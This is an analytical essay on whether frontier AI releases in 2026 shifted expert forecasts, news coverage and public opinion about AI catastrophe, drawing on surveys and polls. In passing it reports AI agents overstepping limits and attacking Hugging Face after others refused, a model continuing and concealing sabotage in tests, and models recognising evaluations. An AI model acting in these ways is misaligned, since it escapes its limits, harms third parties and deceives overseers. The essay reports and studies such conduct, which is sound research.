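Some agents objected to parts of the work on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place. A low rate of bad behaviour gives little protection when there are so many agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of refusing to take part, there would still be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one went ahead. OpenAI found that the real agents adopted goals from one another, so they weren't independent, which makes matters worse.

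Engadget saw a failure of safeguards in a research setting, not a sign that AI agents were about to take over. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro. Bayes' rule helps clarify their disagreement. Suppose someone thinks that an incident like this had a 60 per cent chance of happening by mid-2026 if the world is heading for a loss-of-control catastrophe, and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. The ratio is then 2. Khlaaf, who blamed basic engineering failures, might reply that carelessness made such an incident likely in any case. If that raises the second figure to 50 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.2. These numbers are invented too, but the May and June failures are a reason to choose a ratio nearer 2, because OpenAI knew by July that its agents had been getting out.

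### What people predicted in the spring

Most of these claims date from April 2026. Friedman expressed his fear about the power grid in the column that Marcus was answering. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had urged policymakers to consider not only what a criminal might ask of Mythos Preview but also what a capable model does when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits.

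| Claim | Who made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| No immediate threat | Marcus | No disaster by late July, but few people had access to the model |
| An incremental advance | Marcus | About right for general ability; wrong for writing attacks |
| Open-weight models can do a fair amount of the same work | Marcus | True of recognising flaws, but Kimi K3 was still far behind at writing attacks in July |
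| Children might accidentally blow up the power grid | Friedman | Nothing of the kind by late July |
| General access would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software | Commentators quoted in *How good is Mythos?* | Untested, because Anthropic withheld the model |
| Progress might become several times faster | *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, as an unlikely possibility | No sign of it in Epoch AI's index by the end of July |
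| The model's behaviour under weak limits matters as much as misuse | IST | The attack on Hugging Face, by another company's models |

The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems, because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the people most likely to cause one. GPT-5.5 was a better test because it was released to the public in April, and Epoch AI noted in June that no cyber catastrophe had followed. But GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at writing attacks, so the lack of a catastrophe in its first weeks is weak evidence of what would have happened if the public had had access to Mythos Preview.

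AISI had published its doubts about well-defended systems within weeks of the announcement, so alarmed commentators have less excuse for their claims about almost any computer and nearly all software. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the July attack a warning shot and wanted much stricter regulation, but in Common Dreams he still described the evidence as arriving "absent a significant real-world incident".

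IST came closest to predicting the attack. It identified the conditions under which the attack happened less than three months later, though it did not forecast a particular attack. It also argued that testing before release could not be the main safeguard, and the stronger of OpenAI's two models had never been released.

Of the predictions, the faster trend would have mattered most if it had come true. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if the length of task an AI system could complete doubled every month, systems would handle tasks that take a person several years by the end of 2026. It offered this calculation to show what was at stake, and said that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. That looks right so far. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, close to that trend,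 and no public model released by the end of July scored higher.

### What would bear on existential risk

A high hacking score has little to do with existential risk by itself, because people can usually rebuild after a cyberattack. Evidence is relevant to existential risk specifically when it concerns whether people could regain control after losing it. The clearest bad sign would be a system that kept running and gaining resources while capable people tried hard to stop it.

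Another warning sign would be a model that hid its aims from its testers. AISI tested Mythos Preview for sabotage, and IST describes the results. The model never started sabotaging work on its own. But when testers put it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as earlier models, and it concealed what it was doing in most of those cases. This is worrying, but the testers had set up the start of the sabotage, so the result can't show that the model would ever reach that point on its own.

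The model's good behaviour is also hard to interpret. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. A dangerous model would behave well if it suspected a test, and so would a safe one, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of safety (the likelihood ratio moves towards 1). Good behaviour would be much more reassuring from a model that could not recognise the test.

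The speed at which AI systems improve their successors also matters, because people might have no time to find and correct a mistake. In an informal Anthropic poll, 130 staff volunteers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, on average, as working without AI. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled in speed, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Ryan Greenblatt, whom *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites, calculated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

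Anthropic also said that human researchers had made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from AI, but it gave the details only to outside reviewers. If a laboratory showed that its models were responsible for most of such a jump, and the next jump came sooner, that would be much stronger evidence about existential risk than another record in a hacking test. Epoch AI's steady trend line is evidence that this had not happened by July, but it covers only released models.

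## Whether releases change expert opinion

AI researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did in 2022, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe have changed much less. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has asked authors at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions since 2016. By chance, one of its surveys ended about three months before ChatGPT was released, and the next took place seven months after GPT-4's release.

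### Before ChatGPT and after GPT-4

The earlier of the two surveys, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ran from June to August 2022. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability for the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves to find the year by which the chance reached 50 per cent. Both steps take judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the resulting year is less exact than it looks.

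| Survey | Notable releases since the previous one | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First survey | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| June to August 2022 | GPT-2, GPT-3 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The expected date moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, then by about 12 years in the next fourteen months. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) puts the second shift at 13 to 48 years, depending on the question. Researchers asked when every occupation could be fully automated moved their estimate by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.

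Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the questions about tasks and jobs should get similar answers. In the 2024 survey the answers were still 56 years apart, and the organisers don't know why. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than its size.

The surveys can't show how much of the change came from ChatGPT, from GPT-4, or from the public debate that followed both. But the forecast date had barely moved in the previous six years, so the releases are the most likely cause of the sudden change.

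In 2016, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median was the same in 2022 and 2023. A more direct question in 2023 asked for the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who answered.

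This combination makes sense for people who had always expected human-level AI eventually, because ChatGPT gave them some evidence about when it would come but very little about whether anyone could control it.

### The median that doubled

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a median of 10 per cent for the same direct question. The median was twice the 2023 figure, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

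A median can double when hardly anyone changes their mind, because people answer in round numbers. If 51 of 101 researchers answer 5 per cent and the other 50 answer 10 per cent, the median is 5 per cent. If one person then switches from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10 per cent, while the mean rises by about 0.05 percentage points. Something like this probably happened between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extinction-level outcome, depending on the question. In 2024, the share was 51 per cent across three versions of the question combined.

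Wording alone can have as large an effect. AI Impacts gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, and its methods *FAQ* reports that the 2023 versions had medians of either 5 or 10 per cent. The 10 per cent median came from a version about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than all of them together.

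The response rate also fell, from 17 per cent in 2022 to 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), which presented the 2023 results, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the organisers could only compare groups they could identify beforehand, and nobody knows how worried the people who didn't answer were. The organisers also think staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

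The researchers' answers varied widely around both medians. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that in 2024 a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 per cent and a quarter were at or above 25 per cent. The researchers also disagreed about the best pace of progress over the next five years, with 34 per cent preferring faster progress, 34 per cent slower progress and 29 per cent the current speed.

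Other surveys asked different questions and got very different results. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, of whom only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about misinformation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower threshold for disaster, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, the 272 experts it surveyed judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching that threshold by 2030 if nothing changed. The number fell to five if governments and companies took practical precautions.

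### A panel two weeks after Mythos

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so a change in its results could come from a change in who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by surveying the same panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records) repeatedly. It ran one round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, starting about two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

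The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares 264 experts' and superforecasters' estimates of how important AI will be by 2040 with those they gave the previous summer. The estimates use a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 per cent moved up by more than one level and 11 per cent moved down by more than one. These are small changes for nine months that included GPT-5 and Mythos Preview. But the scale measures importance, so someone could move up it without becoming more worried about risk.

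Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here meant a system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Sixteen months earlier, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given 2042 for a harder standard that included physical work. Evidently, the choice of experts and question can affect forecasts more than a year of releases does. The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which isn't quite the same as when it would exist. It had already corrected an earlier report because of a Forecasting Research Institute question with similar framing.

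The panel was less successful at predicting the next few months. The median expert forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was more than four-fifths of the way to the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar error on a hard programming benchmark. The median expert expected models to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. If experts keep underestimating progress, they will probably have to bring their forecast dates forward again.

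In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again.

Releases that convince experts AI is advancing rapidly would not necessarily convince them that catastrophe is likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, expert panellists assumed that AI would advance rapidly by 2030 and estimated the chance that it would then kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their median estimate was 10 per cent.

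### Weeks of argument without agreement

The institute had studied this gap between speed and danger in 2023 by having 22 people who disagreed about the risk debate it for weeks. The "concerned" group were all specialists in the field, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

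The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic at 0.12 per cent would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not to reach 20 per cent. If each alarming release were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, the sceptic would need to see nearly eight.

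Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said GPT-4 had made politicians and the public pay more attention to the risk, which they thought made a catastrophe less likely. A release can therefore lower someone's estimate of the danger even when it shows that AI is more capable than expected.

The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent testers that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected that learning whether testers had found this would close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

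More general beliefs divided the sceptics from the concerned group. The sceptics saw extinction as an extraordinary claim that needed very strong evidence, and they expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The concerned group thought that systems more intelligent than people, with goals nobody could reliably set, were dangerous unless someone proved otherwise. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would do severe harm in that time, such as halving the population or making most people's lives very poor.

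Another explanation is that many experts don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with basic safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Ignorance may cause the lack of concern, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to study it. Ignorance can't explain the 2023 result, because those sceptics had spent weeks hearing the arguments. In a small pilot study with the institute, METR (2025) started from the problem that people looking at the same measurements of AI's research ability disagree about what would follow from them, a disagreement that better information doesn't resolve.

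### Public changes of mind

A few famous researchers changed their views far more than the survey averages shifted. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Yoshua Bengio says he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries" but it might take only a few years. Both men, like the researchers surveyed, came to expect such AI sooner, but they also became much more worried. In September 2026 Hinton said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

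The best-known warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, within days of GPT-6 Astra's first release. He had spent three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said colleagues had told him privately that they were afraid. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10 per cent within the next decade" in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The warning drew a wider response from American lawmakers than earlier ones from laboratory staff had.

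Coxon's complaint was about the companies' conduct, and if he is right about his colleagues, many of them were worried long before he resigned. Hubinger's figure can't show that he changed his mind either, because he didn't say what he thought before.

Other researchers then gave higher figures, which *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, without specifying a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates differ in timeframe and conditions, so averaging them or reading them as a rising trend would be misleading.

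Experts who publicly change their minds are also a biased sample. A researcher who resigns in fear makes the news, while one whose views a new model doesn't change has nothing to announce. If 50 researchers became more worried after a release and 50 became less worried, the average might not move. But if ten of the first group and only one of the second spoke out, the field as a whole would seem to have become more worried.

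The non-profit Palisade Research admits to this selection problem in its interviews with current and former laboratory staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say, and that safety staff were over-represented. Such selection can affect results greatly. When organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of AI Impacts' direct question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent.

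There is some bias the other way, since people who depend on a laboratory for their salary and shares have reasons to keep quiet. They may know things that conference authors don't, so their warnings deserve attention as testimony about what happens inside the companies, but those warnings are poor evidence of what researchers in general believe.

### Outside the laboratories

Academics mostly responded to that September's events by talking about regulation. On 29 September, after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with scientists' comments, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. In it, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that companies might use outside evaluation to capture regulation for their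 own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that "slowing down AI development isn't the point" and asked for enforceable rules written by governments.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He thought companies should slow deployment while research continued, because tests of single agents can't always predict how a group of them will behave. He noted that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. None of the three gave a probability of catastrophe or reported a change of mind. They were reacting to evidence that one product was unreliable, and their proposals would make sense to someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent.

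Two small polls that autumn found researchers still divided. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted frontier development to slow down. The margin of error is more than nine percentage points, so the poll doesn't establish a difference from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which 34 per cent preferred slower progress. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number.

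The clear change in 2026 was in whose views got attention. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article from that September, reports that people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation brought them back to attention. Yet half the researchers in AI Impacts' survey had already put the risk at 10 per cent or more in December 2024, when such views got little attention. They answered more than a year before Mythos Preview and the July attack, so their estimates may have risen since.

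## Whether releases change media coverage and public opinion

News outlets wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT came out, and by the following August many more Americans were worried about it. Later releases, including Claude Mythos Preview, hardly moved the national average, although people under 30 kept growing more worried. Most of the survey questions weren't about catastrophe, so the results are only indirect evidence about fear of extinction.

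### The news after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, a little over six times as many, although the researchers call the rise in attention tenfold in their abstract. Some sites had hardly covered AI before the launch, and only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months.

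To compare the language of the two periods, the researchers used software that labels the kind of situation a word calls to mind. "Warning", for example, implies someone who warns and something they warn about. The software labelled 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers picked out the labels related to danger, such as risk, weapons and theft. The share of articles with at least one of these labels rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Warnings tripled as a share of all labels.

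Articles with some language of danger became more common mainly because there were more articles overall, and much less because the tone changed. By these figures, there were about 50 such articles a month before the launch and about 377 after it. If their share of all articles had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317.

Two of the researchers also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from particular uses of AI, such as fraud, and much of the rest from unspecified threats. But the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9 per cent, although their number rose from 15 before the launch to 100 after it. Mentions of the term are an imperfect measure of interest in existential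 risk, since a journalist can write about extinction without using it.

Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. The later six months also included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, all of which gave reporters warnings to quote. The researchers found the articles through Google, whose results may skew towards recent pages and so exaggerate the rise. But on most of the sites, half or more of the later articles named ChatGPT, so its release was very probably the main reason for the extra coverage.

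### Which dangers reached readers

Swedish opinion pages also carried more warnings about both short-term and long-term AI risks after ChatGPT, but the short-term warnings increased most. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Three readers each sorted a share of the articles by main argument. They classed 31 as warnings about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 11 as warnings about long-term or existential risks. The other 32 made no argument about risk.

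The long-term group is small enough for one person to shape, and one mathematician wrote four of its 11 articles. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of them. The Swedish articles are a small piece of evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms, because newspapers gave most of the extra space to those harms even in the year of the pause letter.

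In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 12,385 articles from six countries that described harm from AI. They used a language model to summarise the harms and sort them into seven types. In the American articles, 37 per cent covered economic, social or environmental harm and 31 per cent covered deliberate misuse. Another 20 per cent covered unsafe or failing systems, a category that combines loss of control with ordinary faults.

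Within that last category, right-wing American outlets focused on AI that might cause mass harm or wipe out humanity, while left-wing ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. Two readers could therefore both learn from the news that AI is unsafe but have very different dangers in mind. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a sixth of the articles they identified, mostly because pages were missing or behind paywalls. They also didn't measure change over time, and their collection ends in October 2024. None of these three studies can show how Mythos Preview affected coverage.

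### Who joined the conversation

Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied who tweeted about ChatGPT in its first two months and when each user joined in, and estimated users' countries and occupations from their profiles. About 31 per cent of the tweets were positive and 51 per cent neutral, which leaves about 18 per cent negative.

Programmers and statisticians were among the first to comment on ChatGPT. People whose jobs require a lot of writing tended to comment later and were less positive. On 10 December 2022 a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and art directors objected angrily on grounds of ethics, artistic integrity and the value of creative work.

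The conversation became more critical over time, and the researchers attribute this mainly to sceptics joining, not to early users changing their minds. For example, if 40 of the first 100 people to comment are favourable and 20 of the next 100 are, the favourable share falls from 40 to 30 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Later arrivals were less positive, which fits this explanation. But the researchers used each user's average attitude, so they could not tell whether individual users' views had shifted.

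### One large jump in six surveys

Pollsters largely avoid this problem because they choose whom to ask. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, has asked adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results from all six surveys.

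| Survey | Main releases since the previous survey | All adults more concerned than excited | Under 30 | 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First survey | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| July to August 2023 | GPT-4 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

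Public concern about AI had barely risen two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, which complicates the common view that ChatGPT caused the later jump. Pew held its 2022 interviews between 12 and 18 December, according to its questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2023), and found that concern had risen by only one point in a year. It rose 14 points over the next seven and a half months, as more people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4 and newspapers printed far more warnings. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that this was "a notable shift in public opinion". AI researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI at around the same time.

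A change in who had heard of AI can't explain the rise in concern. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that concern rose by 16 points, to 47 per cent, among people who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points, to 58 per cent, among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned both before and after the rise, so average concern would have fallen if people had only moved from hearing a little to hearing a lot and adopted the views of their new group.

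Since 2023 the national figure has stayed within two points. The rise from 50 to 52 per cent between 2025 and 2026 could be chance, because samples of 5,023 and 3,488 people can easily differ by two points when opinion hasn't changed. GPT-5, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 all came out between those two surveys.

Although average concern held steady, between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Concern among under-30s grew by eight points in each of the last two years, so the rise didn't speed up in the year of Mythos Preview. Worry about jobs is a more likely cause than any one model. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026.

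Another limitation of Pew's question is that it concerns AI in daily life, which brings to mind chatbots and customer service before extinction. It also doesn't measure strength of feeling, so someone who was mildly uneasy about AI in 2023 and terrified of it by 2026 would have given the same answer both times. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked about risk directly in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. When people who had rated the risks as high explained why in their own words, their most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections.

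### Asking about the end of the human race

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In March 2025, 37 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, and by June the figure was 43 per cent. Only 16 per cent were very concerned in June.

That is a fairly large rise for three months, but neither of the two most discussed releases of 2025 easily explains it. DeepSeek published R1 in January, before the first survey, and GPT-5 came out in August, after the second. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative also rose, from 40 per cent in March to 47 per cent in June, so fear of extinction may have grown as part of a general rise in pessimism about AI. Two surveys are also too few to establish a trend.

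Other wordings produce much higher figures. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The figures of 70 per cent in 2023 and 43 per cent in 2025 do not show that fear fell, because people can support precautions against something they don't personally worry about, as many do with asteroids. The 2023 question also asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. About 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 student survey, so the result depends on who is asked as well as on the wording.

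### The same people before and after Mythos

The best evidence about Mythos Preview comes from a panel survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed American adults before and after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The first round ran from 17 February to 20 March and the second from 16 June to 19 July. Each round included roughly 1,300 people, and 1,241 took part in both.

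| Opinion | February to March | June to July | Change in points | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |

Nearly everyone answered twice, so a change in who took part can't explain the results. Annenberg also averaged the changes in each person's answers. On that measure, the share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, with a range from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. A large overall rise in pessimism is therefore very unlikely.

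The panel can't isolate the effect of Mythos Preview because it has no control group. The announcement was national news, so there was no similar group of people who lived through the same four months without it or its coverage. Comparing people who had heard of Mythos with people who hadn't would be a poor substitute, since people who follow AI news differ from those who don't in many other ways. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 also came out between the two rounds. If Mythos raised pessimism by three points and a useful new product lowered it by five, the panel would show only a two-point fall.

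Still, opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points in the same panel, so the flat result on AI's overall impact doesn't mean that its members never change their answers.

Many respondents may not have heard about Mythos. The share who had heard a lot or a great deal about AI was 45 per cent in the spring and 43 per cent in the summer. Ordinary people could not try Mythos themselves, as they could with ChatGPT. Someone who did hear the warning could also have raised their estimate of the chance of a cyber disaster from 2 to 4 per cent and still given the same answer about AI's overall impact.

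Pew's 2026 survey ended in June and Annenberg's interviews on 19 July, too early to capture any response to OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, or to the warnings from Coxon and the chief executives in September. Those events were much easier for the public to understand than a restricted model's test scores, so the flat results from the first half of the year are a poor guide to opinion in the autumn.

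### An hour of argument at Harvard

A direct argument can quickly change some people's estimates, though the change may not last. On 11 March 2026, four weeks before the Mythos announcement, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

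The survey used AI Impacts' direct question about extinction, but added the assumption that companies would continue largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

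Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, though they answered anonymously. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. The study tested the effect of a talk, not a release, so it is only indirect evidence here. A famous release may lead many people to hear the arguments for the first time, and if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, the first such release should have the largest effect. That would help explain why concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. But concern also jumped that year among people who had already heard a lot about AI, which this explanation doesn't predict.

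### How much catastrophe matters to people

People can be afraid of a danger when a pollster mentions it but rarely think about it otherwise. Surveys that list dangers measure this prompted fear well, but they are much weaker evidence of what people care about most. The figures below come from different questions, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Danger | What people told the pollster | Share of Americans |
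|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew, June 2026) | 71% |
| Lost jobs | AI's effect on employment will be negative (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 58% |
| Privacy | AI's effect on privacy and data security will be negative (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 69% |
| Misinformation | AI's effect on the accuracy of online news will be negative (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 51% |
| Extinction | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, June 2025) | 43% |

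Fewer people worry about extinction than expect harm to jobs or privacy, but 43 per cent do, which is a lot for a danger that many experts consider remote. The gap is wider among people with strong views, with 45 per cent expecting a very negative effect on privacy and only 16 per cent very concerned about extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but terrible could reasonably give it more weight than a near-certain loss of privacy, and none of these questions measured that.

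The open-ended answers that Kennedy and colleagues collected are better evidence of priorities because people had to name the danger themselves. They most often named damage to skills and relationships. People in the experiments on distraction also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

Opposition to data centres suggests that people respond most strongly to effects on their own communities and households. Between the two Annenberg rounds, opposition grew in every age group, including by 16 points among people aged 65 and over, while overall public opinion of AI barely changed. Some opponents may fear AI itself, but others may be worried about their electricity bills. In the spring, 38 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs.

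Support for regulation is much broader than fear of extinction. In the summer round, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 per cent of adults thought it had done too much. In the spring, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought the government was doing too little, so politicians already had public backing for new rules.

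## What governments did by executive action

Nearly two-thirds of Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before Claude Mythos Preview was released, so public opinion can't explain why governments acted when they did. A president or minister can act within days, without waiting for a legislature, so if releases affect policy at all, the effect should appear first in executive action.

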